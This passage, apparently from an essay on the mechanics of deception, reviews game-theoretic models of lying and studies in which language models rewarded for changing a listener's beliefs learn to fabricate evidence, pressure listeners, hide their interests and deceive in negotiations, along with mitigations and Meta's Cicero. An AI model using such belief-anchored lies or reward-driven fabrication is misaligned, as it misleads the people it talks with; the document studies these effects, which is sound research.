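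Crawford calculates when this pattern holds, assuming that believers are three times as common as inverters and liars are three times as common as truth-tellers. Believers must make up less than 58% of receivers, and Sophisticated players less than 26% of senders. If believers are more common than that, the sender does better by announcing Normandy and attacking Calais. If Sophisticated players are common on both sides, they cancel out each other's gains and earn no more than the Mortals.

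The model limits premise 3 in two ways. A lie can succeed even though the listener knows that the speaker is an enemy, and the Allies cannot improve their position by finding a message that looks disinterested, because the Germans expect every Allied message to serve the Allies. The Allies need to know whether receivers, as a population, are more likely to believe an enemy's message or to invert it. Crawford suggests that players could learn this from other, loosely similar conflicts, so they would not have to work out what a particular German general thinks.

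A listener who believes the opposite of every message is no safer than one who believes every message. *Deceived while Rational* (Crawford, 2019) takes an example from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*. The defeated general Cao Cao can flee by an easy main road or by the rough Huarong Road. His pursuer, Kongming, waits on the Huarong Road and lights campfires there. Cao Cao takes the fires for a bluff, goes that way and is caught. Kongming deceived him with a true message because he expected Cao Cao to assume it was a lie.

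### A buyer who hides what it wants

So far, the listener's view of the speaker's interests has been fixed. In practice, listeners work out what a speaker wants partly from its actions, and a speaker who knows this can choose its actions to mislead them. Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023) simulated this with a buyer and a seller in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*.

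The buyer values an apple and an orange at amounts that add up to 10, and the seller does not know these values. The fruits lie at the ends of two corridors whose lengths also add up to 10. The buyer walks to one fruit, eats it, and earns its value minus the distance walked. The seller sees which fruit the buyer chose and how far it walked, then sets prices that add up to 10 for another apple and another orange. The buyer buys one of these and earns its value minus the price, while the seller earns the price.

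A naive buyer treats the two choices separately. If it walks eight steps to the apple, the seller infers that it values apples at 8 or more and charges just under 8. A planning buyer foresees this. Suppose the apple is one step away and the orange nine, and the buyer values them at 0.5 and 9.5. After subtracting the steps walked, it would gain 0.5 from the orange and lose 0.5 on the apple. The naive buyer tends to take the orange, after which the seller can charge it almost 9 for the next one. The planning buyer takes the apple, giving up one point to hide how much it wants oranges. When the apple is within about two steps, the planning buyer takes it whatever its preferences.

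A sceptical seller expects the ruse. When the apple is that close, the seller ignores the buyer's choice and prices the fruits as if it had seen nothing. But if the buyer walks to the more distant fruit, the seller takes this as very strong evidence that the buyer prefers it. A buyer that reasons deeply enough to anticipate the sceptical seller can do little to deceive it. This buyer behaves much like the planning buyer and adds only small ruses, mostly when the fruits are about equally far away.

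One of the three ways Alon and colleagues measure the deception is mutual information, which is how much the first choice reveals about the buyer's preferences. In a simplified version where buyers never choose at random, a naive buyer five steps from both fruits takes the apple whenever it values the apple above 5. This choice rules out half the possible values, so it reveals one bit of information. If the apple is one step away, the naive buyer takes it whenever it values the apple above 1, so its choice reveals 0.47 bits on average. The planning buyer always takes the apple, so its choice reveals nothing.

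The second measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is how far the buyer's choice moves the seller's beliefs. In the simplified case with the apple one step away, a naive buyer who takes the apple moves the seller's beliefs by only 0.15 bits, but one who walks to the orange moves them by 3.32 bits. The planning buyer avoids the walk to the orange, which is rare and revealing. The divergence is zero wherever the sceptical seller ignores the choice.

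The third measure applies the same formula to the gap between how the buyer actually behaves and how the seller assumes it behaves. This gap is large when the planning buyer meets a seller who takes its choices at face value, and much smaller when the deeper buyer meets the sceptical seller.

Neither agent was rewarded directly for hiding or doubting. The buyer wanted fruit and low prices, the seller wanted high prices, and each could model the other. The simulation shows that modelling the listener is enough to produce deception, but not whether it is necessary, because the designers gave both agents that ability.

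The returns to deeper reasoning also seem to fall quickly. Saad and colleagues describe a contest in which the deceiver reasons one order above its target, so an investigator has to model how the deceiver is modelling the investigator. They cite a 2023 simulation by Ştefan Sarkadi in which deception drives agents to model one another more deeply. In the fruit game, this escalation nearly ends once the seller becomes sceptical. Deeper reasoning also takes more computation. If an agent considers five possible models of its opponent at each level, it must solve 25 planning problems at depth two and 125 at depth three.

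Too much depth can hurt the listener as well. Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, simulated a 12-round game. In each round, a sender proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the receiver rejects the split, neither gets anything. One sender makes random offers, and another raises its offer after a rejection and lowers it after an acceptance. A strategic sender opens with a fairly high offer to pass as random, then offers very little. A simple receiver mistakes it for the random sender and accepts the low offers, because rejecting them would not change what a random sender offers next.

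A receiver that reasons more deeply sees through the strategic sender, but it also suspects senders that have no strategy. It needed an average of five rounds to recognise a random sender, while the simple receiver needed two. It also mistook the sender that would have raised its offers for a random one, and accepted low offers. Because it rarely rejected an offer, it never saw the evidence that would have corrected this mistake.

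A listener that reasons less deeply about other minds than the speaker does cannot work out what the speaker intends, but it may still notice that the speaker's behaviour does not fit any type it knows. In *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) built agents that respond to such a mismatch defensively, for instance by leaving the game. This limits what the speaker can gain from reasoning more deeply.

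### How far people go

Experiments with adults suggest that most people take only a few steps of this reasoning. Crawford reviews a 2010 study by Wang, Spezio and Camerer, in which a sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and sent a receiver a message about it. The receiver then chose a number and did best by matching the true one. The sender wanted the receiver's choice to be 0, 1 or 2 higher than the true number.

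When their interests differed, senders exaggerated and receivers discounted what they were told, and behaviour clustered around one, two or three steps of mutual adjustment. Receivers discounted too little, so their choices were still too high on average. Even a simple exaggeration benefited the sender somewhat when receivers knew about the conflict of interest.

People can also forget to ask why someone is making them an offer. In a 2014 experiment by Brocas, Carrillo, Camerer and Wang, which Crawford's review also covers, two players could bet on which of three equally likely states, A, B or C, was true. The first player learned whether the state was C, and the second learned whether it was A. If either passed, both got 10. If both bet, the payoffs were as follows:

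| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| Second player | 0 | 30 | 5 |

A first player who knows that the state is A or B might expect to average 15 from betting. But the second player would never bet in A, so the bet would go ahead only in B, where the first player gets 5. The first player should pass unless the state is C. A second player who sees this should also pass, because in C they get only 5. So there should be no bets, yet about half the participants bet. Many of their choices matched one, two or three steps of this argument.

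Research on children connects lying with an understanding of other minds. Children begin to lie spontaneously between the ages of two and three, according to *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations*. The paper also cites experiments in which better liars did better on tasks that require theory of mind. Two meta-analyses, by Sai and colleagues and by Lee and Imuta, found a correlation between the two abilities.

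A correlation between lying and understanding other minds might only mean that both improve with age, so a training study by Ding and colleagues is more informative. When three-year-olds who had been unable to lie were taught about beliefs and other mental states, they began to deceive regularly. Children who were taught about physical concepts instead were less inclined to lie.

The most relevant evidence on second-order beliefs comes from Talwar, Gordon and Lee (2007), who told children aged 6 to 11 not to peek at the answer to a quiz question. About half peeked, and most of those denied it. Children who did better on second-order belief tasks were better at keeping their later answers consistent with the denial, which is harder than telling the initial lie. None of these studies tested whether children choose a story because it makes them look disinterested.

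Some people deceive successfully without being able to say what their opponent will think. *Deceptive behaviour in autism*, a research review, describes a study in which autistic children with a better understanding of first-order false beliefs tried to deceive more often (correlation 0.46). In another study, training in first-order theory of mind improved performance in a deception game. But in a third, of 14 autistic adolescents and adults, six passed a deception task and only two of those six could predict where the opponent would look for the hidden object. The sample is tiny, and a person may use a belief without being able to report it. Still, the result is a reason not to treat every successful deception as evidence of explicit reasoning about the opponent's mind.

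A liar needs less skill if listeners do not act on their doubts. Robinson and colleagues asked six language models to rate how much advice would help with a task, on a scale from −1 to 1. On average, every model rated malicious advice below zero and helpful advice above it. Yet when the models carried out the tasks, malicious advice reduced their success rate by about 41 percentage points. They often followed advice that they could tell was bad. Selective truths, like those of the drug-company researcher in Fang and colleagues' example, may not raise doubts at all.

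### Bluffing without modelling a mind

The main objection to premise 3 is that a strategy can mislead people even if the agent using it has no model of what they think. In Ward and colleagues' war game, for example, the signaller always defends and the target attacks only if the signaller retreats. Strong and weak signallers both defend, so the target learns nothing from the move and still thinks the signaller is 90% likely to be strong. The target gets 1 for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone, so it averages 0.9 by holding back and would average 0.1 by attacking.

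The signaller cannot do better either. A strong signaller earns 3 by defending and 0 by retreating, and a weak one earns 2 by defending and 1 by retreating, so the signaller always defends. A program could follow that rule without representing the target's beliefs, or even that the target has beliefs.

Equilibrium theory does not require a liar to represent the listener's mind. Crawford (2024), in *Strategic Thinking*, defines equilibrium by players' decisions, which they might reach by thought, habit or trial and error. A poker player who keeps the same face for every hand conceals the cards without guessing what a particular opponent thinks. Alon and colleagues point out that most research on deception in AI concerns agents that learned to deceive through experience, without an explicit model of their opponents. An agent rewarded for shifting a listener's beliefs could learn in the same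 way.

The objection is sound, but it does not refute a weaker form of premise 3. Always defending works only because the target already thinks the signaller is probably strong. Suppose the payoffs stay the same but only 40% of signallers are strong. If every signaller still defended, the target would do better to attack, and a weak signaller would earn nothing by defending.

In the new equilibrium, weak signallers defend two-thirds of the time. Of every 100 signallers, all 40 strong ones defend, and so do 40 of the 60 weak ones. A signaller who defends is equally likely to be strong or weak, so the target is indifferent between attacking and holding back. The target attacks half of those who defend and everyone who retreats. A weak signaller now earns 1 on average whichever move it makes, so it has no reason to bluff more or less often.

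The right amount of bluffing depends on what the target believes about signallers before it sees their move. If only 20% of signallers were strong, for example, weak ones would bluff by defending a quarter of the time. A program could settle near the right rate through trial and error, because it would lose points whenever it bluffed too much or too little. Its behaviour would fit the target's beliefs even though nothing inside the program represented them.

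The explicit reading of "requires reasoning" is therefore too strong as a general claim, because a liar need not think about how the listener sees its interests. The behavioural reading still holds for listeners whose trust depends on the liar's apparent interests. To mislead them reliably, a liar must choose stories that fit how they see its interests, however it makes that choice. A liar can mislead a trusting listener without doing this, and no story will mislead a listener who discounts everything.

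Explicitly modelling the listener matters most when the liar has had no chance to practise. Crawford remarks that with enough repetition in a stable setting "even amoebas can learn to play an equilibrium", but that people in a new setting have to think strategically. A bluff learned by trial and error suits the listeners the liar practised on. It may fail on a new listener who has just read that the speaker is biased, and the liar will have to fail many times before its habits change. A liar that models the listener can change its story before it speaks. In a single conversation with a wary stranger, some model of the listener may be the only dependable way to choose a lie the stranger will believe.

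## How an agent rewarded for changing minds learns to disregard truth

Premises 4 and 5 are about what a speaker learns from reward. If trial and error can teach a program to bluff, what it ends up saying depends on what earns it points. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, define the effectiveness of persuasion as

J = *μ*<sub>T</sub> − *μ*<sub>0</sub>.

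Here *μ*<sub>0</sub> is the probability the listener assigns to the desired claim before the conversation, and *μ*<sub>T</sub> is the probability after the last of T messages. If a juror starts out 10% sure that the accused is guilty and ends up 70% sure, the prosecutor's reward is 0.6. Both terms are the listener's beliefs, so the guilt of the accused and the accuracy of the prosecutor's statements affect the reward only if they affect what the juror believes.

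### A true story and a false one

Suppose that in a game of Diplomacy, Austria wants Germany to believe that an attack from the west is coming. Germany thinks there is a 5% chance that England will attack and a 40% chance that France will, and does not expect both, so it initially puts the chance of a western attack at 45%. As before, it thinks there is an 80% chance that Austria is friendly and warns only of real attacks, while a hostile Austria would give the warning whether or not it was true. In reality, England is about to attack and France is not.

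| Austria's story | True? | Germany's belief in the story beforehand | Germany's belief in a western attack afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England will attack | Yes | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| France will attack | No | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.34 |

In 100 situations like this one, Germany would hear the warning about England 24 times. England would be about to attack in 5 of those cases, and in the other 19 a hostile Austria would give the warning even though England was not. France would attack in 8 of those 19, so a western attack would follow 13 of the 24 warnings, or 54%. For the warning about France, a western attack would follow 41 of 52, or 79%.

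The false story earns nearly four times as much reward as the true one, so an agent that tries both and repeats whichever earns more will settle on the false one. The agent need not prefer lying, because the story blaming France would have earned the same reward if France had been the real attacker.

Truth can still affect the agent's score through what the listener knows. If Germany judges well, events it thinks 40% likely happen more often than events it thinks 5% likely, so an agent that picks the more plausible story will be right more often than one that picks at random. False stories are even riskier if the listener can check a claim during the conversation. But anything Germany discovers after the last message does not lower Austria's score, unless the two meet again and Germany remembers.

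Perceived interest enters the objective in the same way. It needs no separate term, because a listener who discounts a self-serving story ends up with a lower *μ*<sub>T</sub>. The objective therefore rewards Austria for avoiding the Russian story that Germany would take as a plea for help. Under premise 4, however, the agent can learn this only if some of the listeners it practises on distrust self-serving stories.

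### Lies built on the listener's own opinion

*A Reputation Game Simulation* (Enßlin, Kainz and Bœhm, 2022) describes precisely how to fit a lie to a listener. Its simulated agents talk only about how honest each of them is, and each tries to look as honest as possible. An opinion of an agent consists of two numbers, roughly how many honest and dishonest statements that agent seems to have made. An agent that seems to have made seven honest statements and one dishonest one has a reputation of (7 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 0.8.

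An honest speaker reports its own opinion. A liar estimates the receiver's opinion and shifts it a little, upwards for itself and its friends and downwards for its enemies:

message = estimated opinion of the receiver + size of the lie × direction.

Suppose Red thinks its enemy Cyan has a reputation of 0.9, but expects Black to rate Cyan at 0.6. If Red is honest, it says 0.9, and if it lies, it might say 0.5. Red's own opinion, which is its best information about the truth, does not appear in the formula for the lie.

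The size of the lie matters because receivers distrust surprising messages. Kainz, Sulik and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Manipulation in Simulated Social Networks*, use a later version of the model in which the receiver gives a message the credibility

1 / (1 + R(1/*x* − 1)),

where *x* is the speaker's reputation with the receiver and R measures how strongly the signs point to a lie. One lie in ten comes with an involuntary tell, like a blush, which makes R infinite and the credibility zero. A confession makes R zero and the credibility 1. In other cases R depends on how surprising the message is.

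A simplified calculation illustrates the trade-off. Let *d* be the size of the lie, measured as its distance from the receiver's opinion in units of typical surprise. Suppose that R equals *d*², and that the receiver moves by *d* times the lie's credibility. A speaker with a reputation of 0.8 moves the receiver by 0.8 with a lie of size 1, by 1 with a lie of size 2, and by 0.8 with a lie of size 4. A less trusted speaker does best with a lie closer to the receiver's opinion. With a reputation of 0.5, the best size is 1, which moves the receiver by 0.5.

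Enßlin and colleagues' agents use a rule of thumb instead of solving this problem. Each agent records how surprising it found the last ten messages and treats the median as normal, both when judging messages and when choosing the size of its own lies. In one simulation, Red repeatedly sent others claims of near-perfect honesty. Two sceptical listeners trusted Red less at first, but after five rounds these wild claims had raised the listeners' idea of a normal level of surprise, and Red's reputation with them began to rise.

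A receiver can also use the recipe to detect lies. The agents that Enßlin and colleagues call smart check whether a message looks more like the speaker's real opinion or like a slightly distorted version of what the speaker thinks the receiver believes. They treat a close match to the latter as evidence of a lie.

The least honest of three agents had an average reputation of about 0.2 over 100 simulations when it lied part of the time, and about 0.4 when it lied in every message. Making it smart as well, which should have helped it choose its lies better, hardly changed its reputation. The most honest agent told the truth 97% of the time and had a reputation of about 0.65, slightly below the 0.7 of an agent that told the truth 80% of the time. The most honest agent contradicted the others' opinions more often, and they took this for dishonesty.

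These results concern how belief-anchored lies affect a group. The designers built the lying strategy into the agents, so the simulations cannot show that a reward would lead an agent to discover it.

### Paying agents for influence

*Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* trains agents through reward in a game where one red player tries to shoot a general, four blue players try to rescue the general, and a green player harvests trees. Players can only move and shoot, and blue players cannot see which side anyone else is on. In half the training runs, red earned a bonus of −log *ρ* for each action, where *ρ* is the factor by which red expects the action to multiply an onlooker's belief that the player is red.

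Suppose red thinks an onlooker would expect a red player to shoot east with probability 0.6, and players in general to do so with probability 0.2. Then *ρ* is 3, and red loses 1.10 points by shooting. If walking towards a tree has probability 0.1 for a red player and 0.2 for players in general, *ρ* is 0.5 and red gains 0.69 points by walking. To compute *ρ*, red has to predict how its actions look to players who have seen less than it has. A player's role determines what it wants, so the bonus in effect rewards red for hiding its interests.

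Blue players gave other players' true roles an average probability of 0.617 against red players trained with the bonus, compared with 0.707 against red players trained without it. A blue player who went only by the number of players on each side would have averaged 0.659. Yet red gained little from this confusion, with its average score rising from −8.71 to −7.21, where −10 means that blue rescued the general.

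Red players that earned points only for the game itself did not learn to hide their role. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* suggests that deception was either less useful in this scenario than expected or too hard to discover. So Premise 4 does not always hold for learning agents, even where hiding one's interests looks useful. The part of the program that predicts onlookers' beliefs is needed only in training. It helps form a habit that red keeps when it later plays without that part.

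*Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) directly rewards language models for what they say in a version of Among Us with four crewmates and one impostor. Before and after each message, the program prompts every living crewmate for its vote and adds up the probabilities they assign to the real impostor. The speaker's reward is the change in this sum. If three crewmates move from 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6, a crewmate who spoke earns 0.6. Impostors get the same reward with its sign reversed.

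A crewmate therefore earns points for leading others to a true belief, which makes this a hard test for premise 5. Sarkar and colleagues found that crewmates often made up evidence anyway, saying whatever would persuade the others to eject the real impostor. The reward depended on whether the conclusion was true, but not on whether the arguments were. Impostors learned to imitate how crewmates talked and to accuse someone else.

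It is unclear how much the reward caused the models to make things up, because the untrained model also did so, though its inventions were less relevant. Models trained with the full method won twice as many games as those trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, but most of the improvement came from training them to identify the impostor, and the reward for speaking added relatively little.

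In both games the program can compare beliefs with a known fact, the identity of the impostor or the red player, but most conversations have no such fact. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, take the reward from the listener alone. Their listener is a language model with a hidden psychological profile. After each turn, the program copies the conversation and uses the copy to ask the listener three yes-or-no questions: whether the persuader has understood the listener's worries, whether the persuader is persuasive, and whether the listener feels more open to the proposal than before. The program then discards the copy, so the persuader never sees the questions.

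For each question, the program takes the probability the model gives to "yes" minus the probability it gives to "no". The average of these differences, *B*, lies between −1 and 1, and the persuader's reward for each turn is half the change in *B*. If *B* goes from −0.4 to −0.1, then to −0.2 and finally to 0.5, the rewards are 0.15, −0.05 and 0.35. They add up to 0.45, which is half the difference between the last value and the first. This total is the persuasion objective again, but the agent now gets a signal about which message helped. The agent also earns points for the listener's final decision and for its strategy as rated by another model, but the reward has no term for truth.

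Liu and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-4B in this way and tested it on 120 new scenarios. The listener fully accepted the proposal in 52.5% of them, compared with 35.8% for the best version trained without the turn-by-turn reward. The listeners differ in how much they trust the persuader's ability, benevolence and integrity, and some resist anything that feels like pressure. An agent that practises on them therefore has a reason to learn how to allay suspicion. The acceptance rates do not show whether Qwen3-4B learned this or only became better at answering objections.

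### What optimisation does to honesty

Several experiments have measured how such rewards affect honesty. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts from real product descriptions, biographies and news articles. For each source, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people chose between them. One training method taught the model to imitate the winning message. Another also taught it to predict the simulated people's reasons, and produced slightly larger gains on average. The instructions told the models to stay truthful, and GPT-4o checked messages written before and after training against their sources.

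The table gives the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged, with the second method used for training.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Disinformation in election messages | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

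Most of the rates rose but remained low, and Llama's social media posts became more accurate. The 188.6% increase in disinformation that El and Zou report for Qwen on social media amounts to about three more posts in a hundred. Misleading claims also did not always help the agent win. With the simpler training method, Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose from about 9 to 15 in 1,024, but its win rate against the untrained model was only 50.08%.

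Human participants preferred the trained Llama's pitch to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%, so what the model learned from simulated customers also worked on real people. It is unclear whether the misleading details made the pitches more persuasive, because the comparison did not separate accurate pitches from inaccurate ones. Some of the invented details seem almost incidental. For example, one pitch for a watch case praised its soft silicone, though the product description did not mention silicone.

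The effect was much larger when Wei and colleagues used the change in belief itself as the reward, with a small bonus for correct formatting. Their models played prosecutors in cases from London's Old Bailey court between 1674 and 1913. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so a judge model could identify claims that had no basis in it. Another language model played the juror and reported its probability of conviction after each of three turns. A neutral juror started at 0.5 and a stubborn one at 0.1.

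After 100 training steps against the stubborn juror, both models raised its belief by an average of 0.86, close to the maximum of 0.9. Before training, Qwen3-4B had raised it by 0.49 and Qwen3-8B by 0.37. During training, the number of fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. The models also pressed the juror more, with phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief", which suits a juror that reports its belief as a probability. Fabrication also increased in conversations about house viewings and nutrition, on which the models had not trained.

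The juror's starting belief affected how often the models fabricated, from 73% of games after training against the neutral juror to nearly all games after training against the stubborn one. The stubborn juror was hard to convince but had no special reason to suspect the prosecutor's motives, so the comparison shows that resistance encourages fabrication, not that the models adapted to a perceived interest.

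Wei and colleagues looked for 42 persuasion strategies in 8,800 conversations to find out what the reward favoured, allowing for differences between cases, models and instructions. Misrepresentation, pressure to believe and false information were among the strategies most strongly associated with a larger change in belief. Some acceptable strategies, such as logical argument, were also associated with a larger change. This fits premise 5 closely, because the reward gave the models no reason to prefer the honest strategies, although it did not single out falsehood.

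In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) let models rewrite their own instructions without changing their weights. Two agents competed for a contract in each of 50 scenarios. A client model saw only their public bids, while an auditor model also saw their real abilities, costs and timelines. After a contest, an agent reflected on it and revised its strategy once. With instructions that did not mention deception, GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48% after the revision, and the share of its turns that contained deception rose from 64% to 78%. The other five models changed in the same direction.

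The agents were already deceptive before any revision, when between 84% and 94% of sessions contained at least one falsehood. Revision made deception more frequent, a change that Ying and colleagues describe as its spontaneous emergence. The agents also won much more often after revision, but it is doubtful whether the extra falsehoods caused the wins. In contests without revision, where agents could question each other, all seven pairings deceived less often when the instructions did not mention deception than when they allowed it. Six of those pairings also had a higher win rate when the instructions did not mention deception, and the seventh had the same rate.

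Some agents received guidance towards honesty when they revised their strategy. With this guidance, Gemini won every contest and deceived in fewer of its turns, only about 40%. But it made more than five distinct deceptive claims per session, compared with fewer than four after a revision without guidance, so its wins are poor evidence that honesty is effective. Guidance towards deception also produced strategies that transferred better to other scenarios. When agents took a strategy from one scenario to nine others, Qwen won all nine with a deceptive strategy and the equivalent of six with the supposedly honest one.

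### Lying or no longer keeping track

A false claim is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false, and the two studies differ on how often their agents believed this. The bidding agents' written reflections suggest that they lied deliberately. After revising without guidance, Gemini explicitly chose deception in 80% of its turns and Qwen in 60%. When asked, the agents also recognised every deception the auditor had found.

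Wei and colleagues tested whether models recognized their own fabrications by extracting the fabricated claims and asking the models whether they were true. One concerned the 1804 trial of Francis Smith for the murder of Thomas Millwood during a ghost scare in Hammersmith. The model had claimed that nobody reported seeing a ghost on the night of the killing, which was not in the evidence. They presented such claims to the model either alone or at the point in the argument where the model had made them.

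As training went on, the models became worse at recognising the same fabrications. They also made more mistakes when the question came in the middle of the argument than on its own. But the later fabrications were easier for any given version of the model to spot. The bidding agents changed similarly when their guidance encouraged deception. Gemini then recognised only 67% of its own deceptions and Qwen 70%.

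These models shifted partly from lying towards the indifference to truth that Frankfurt described. Training did not reward them for distinguishing true claims from false ones, and it gradually weakened their tendency to do so.

Wei and colleagues gave some models extra training to restore their ability to tell fabricated evidence from real evidence, until they were almost always right. But those models still used about as many misaligned strategies as before. Knowing that a claim is false doesn't change an agent's choice if the reward is the same either way.

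### Selective truth and the price of honesty

An agent rewarded for changing minds won't inevitably lie, because a speaker who chooses which truths to reveal may do better than a liar, especially when the listener is on guard. Economists study this as Bayesian persuasion, a theory due to Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow. The speaker commits in advance to a rule for revealing information, and the listener knows the rule.

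Suppose that 30 of every 100 new drugs work, and that a hospital buys a drug only if it is at least 50% sure the drug works. The manufacturer must choose a trial before it knows whether its drug works, and must publish the result. It sells 30 drugs in 100 with a perfect trial. But it could choose a lenient trial that passes every working drug and three in seven of the useless ones. Then 60 drugs pass, half of them work, and the hospital buys all 60. Every published result is true, and the hospital knows exactly how lenient the trial is.

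If the manufacturer could just announce that each drug works, a trusting hospital would buy all 100 and a wary one would buy none. Lying sells more drugs to the trusting hospital, while selective truth sells more to the wary one. But the advantage of selective truth depends on the manufacturer's commitment to publish. In Diplomacy, nothing binds players to a rule for sharing information, so a wary listener cannot rely on one.

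Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, based their experiments on this theory. A language model tried to raise another model's agreement with a claim on a scale from 1 to 7. The strongest persuader, DeepSeek-R1, raised it by an average of 0.23 points with one message and 1.27 points over three rounds. Reinforcement learning increased a small Llama model's three-round gain from 0.21 to 0.38 points, and the trained model also did better against two kinds of listener it had not met in training. The models relied mostly on evidence, credibility and the impact of the proposal.

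This is encouraging for honest persuasion, but not conclusive. The persuader may have made up the evidence it offered, and it was again rewarded for moving the listener towards the claim. Cheng and You present partial disclosure as often more effective than telling everything or nothing. The experiments did not compare a truthful persuader with one that was free to lie.

The other way to avoid lies is to add honesty to the objective. Wei and colleagues describe the aim as maximising the change in belief while keeping an alignment score above some minimum. This constraint can only remove options, so the best result with it can't beat the best result without it. In the Diplomacy example, Austria would have to tell the English story and earn 0.09 instead of 0.34. A penalty can have the same effect. Subtracting 0.3 for each false story would reduce the French one to 0.04, below the 0.09 for the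 true English one.

Wei and colleagues applied a penalty of 0.3 for each kind of misaligned strategy that the judge model found. After 200 steps, this had cut the number of such strategies by 57% for the smaller model and 55% for the larger one. But persuasion improved much less than it did with training on belief alone. The change in the stubborn juror's belief grew by 27% and 26%, compared with about 76% and 132%. The comparison is rough because the models with the penalty also had instructions explaining which strategies were acceptable, and so started from a different point.

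By themselves, those instructions reduced misaligned strategies before training, but training for belief change soon brought the strategies back, even in models that correctly identified the prohibited strategies in their written reasoning. The best compromise combined instructions, a penalty and examples of clean persuasion written by a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini. Misaligned strategies then fell by 72% and 61%, and the change in belief grew by 31% and 49%. The examples made it easier for the models to persuade honestly, presumably because they no longer had to discover good honest arguments by themselves.

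The penalty worked better against pressure than against distortion, which is also harder to define. Suppose France once asked Austria for help against Germany but has since dropped the idea. Austria could truthfully report the request without mentioning that France had dropped it. The message contains no false statement, fits what Germany already fears and might move the army as effectively as the lie would. To count it as deception, a judge would need to know what Austria left out and what it expected Germany to conclude.

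## Cicero: an agent built to state its plans honestly that still misled

Developers can try to keep an agent honest by tying what it writes to what it plans to do, instead of penalising false statements. Meta's researchers took this approach with Cicero, which in 2022 became the first AI system to play Diplomacy at a human level. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues wrote that they had controlled its dialogue "to be largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Whenever Cicero discussed its moves, its message was supposed to match the orders it planned to give that turn. Such an agent should never tell a premeditated lie, but it can still mislead people if it changes its plans afterwards.

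Cicero is now outdated. Its small language model needed training on tens of thousands of human games, whereas newer models can play Diplomacy without this training. It is still a good test case because it had an explicit plan behind its messages.

### From the board to a message

Cicero had a planner that chose moves and a language model that wrote messages. An intent, which was a set of orders for Cicero and for the player it was writing to, linked the two.

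To teach the language model to follow intents, the researchers had to label nearly 13 million messages from human games with the orders each message implied. The orders players actually gave were unreliable labels because players lie and change their minds. The researchers therefore trained a second model to infer the orders from the conversation, and left the 5% of turns that looked most dishonest out of its training data. They identified these turns by estimating how likely the next turn was to begin with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn" (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022, *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*).

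During a game, the planner first predicted every other player's orders. A model trained on human games estimated what a person would do, given the board and the conversation. The planner then adjusted this estimate, on the assumption that players lean towards moves that benefit them. In simplified form, it gave an order *a* a probability proportional to

*τ*(*a*) × exp(*Q*(*a*)/*λ*),

where *τ*(*a*) is the probability from the human model, *Q*(*a*) is the score the player can expect from the order, and a larger *λ* means that the player sticks more closely to human habit.

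Suppose Russia has promised Cicero not to attack, and the human model gives an 80% chance that Russia will keep its word. An attack would raise Russia's expected score by 0.05, on a scale where an outright win is worth 1. If *λ* is 0.3, the predicted chance of an attack rises only from 20% to 23%, but if *λ* is 0.03, it rises to 57%. Because the other player's *λ* was unknown, Cicero allowed for six values, from 0.001 to 0.3 before some adjustments.

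Cicero relied less on a promise if the other player would gain by breaking it, and it had no separate lie detector for incoming messages. This resembles the discounting in premise 1, except that a discounting listener considers what the speaker gains from being believed. Cicero also predicted each player's orders from the conversation it had shared with that player, so when it planned an attack with an ally, it did not assume that the victim knew of the plan.

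The planner then chose the orders that would serve Cicero best against these predictions, with a slight preference for orders that fitted the conversation so far. It also picked the orders that would help Cicero most from those the recipient might plausibly give. The language model wrote a message to fit both sets of orders. In one example, Cicero played England. It asked France, "Mind supporting Edi - Bel?" when it planned to land an army in Belgium with French help, and offered its own support when it planned to help France take Belgium instead.

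Several filters then removed bad messages. Sixteen classifiers screened for nonsense, and another filter rejected messages that would make Cicero's planned orders seem less likely to a reader. In a test, that filter caught 65% of the messages that contradicted the plan. A value filter estimated how the recipient would respond to each of eight possible messages and, if the choice of message made enough difference, discarded the three that were worst for Cicero. Brown and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors, where a player should not announce that they are about to play rock. The developers wanted Cicero to be truthful about any plan it discussed while keeping some plans to itself.

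### Expected moves and perceived interests

None of these steps estimated what the other player thought Cicero stood to gain. The filters came closest. Brown and colleagues describe them as choosing messages that strengthen the partner's belief that Cicero will act as planned and lead the partner to act in ways that help Cicero. Cicero therefore modeled a second-order belief, namely what the partner expected it to do. But a player can predict a move correctly without knowing the motive behind a message.

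The planner also accounted for other players not knowing Cicero's own *λ*. But *λ* only describes how closely a player follows human habit in pursuing a high score, so players with different values of *λ* still want the same thing. The distribution of possible values also stayed the same whatever Cicero said or did to the other player.

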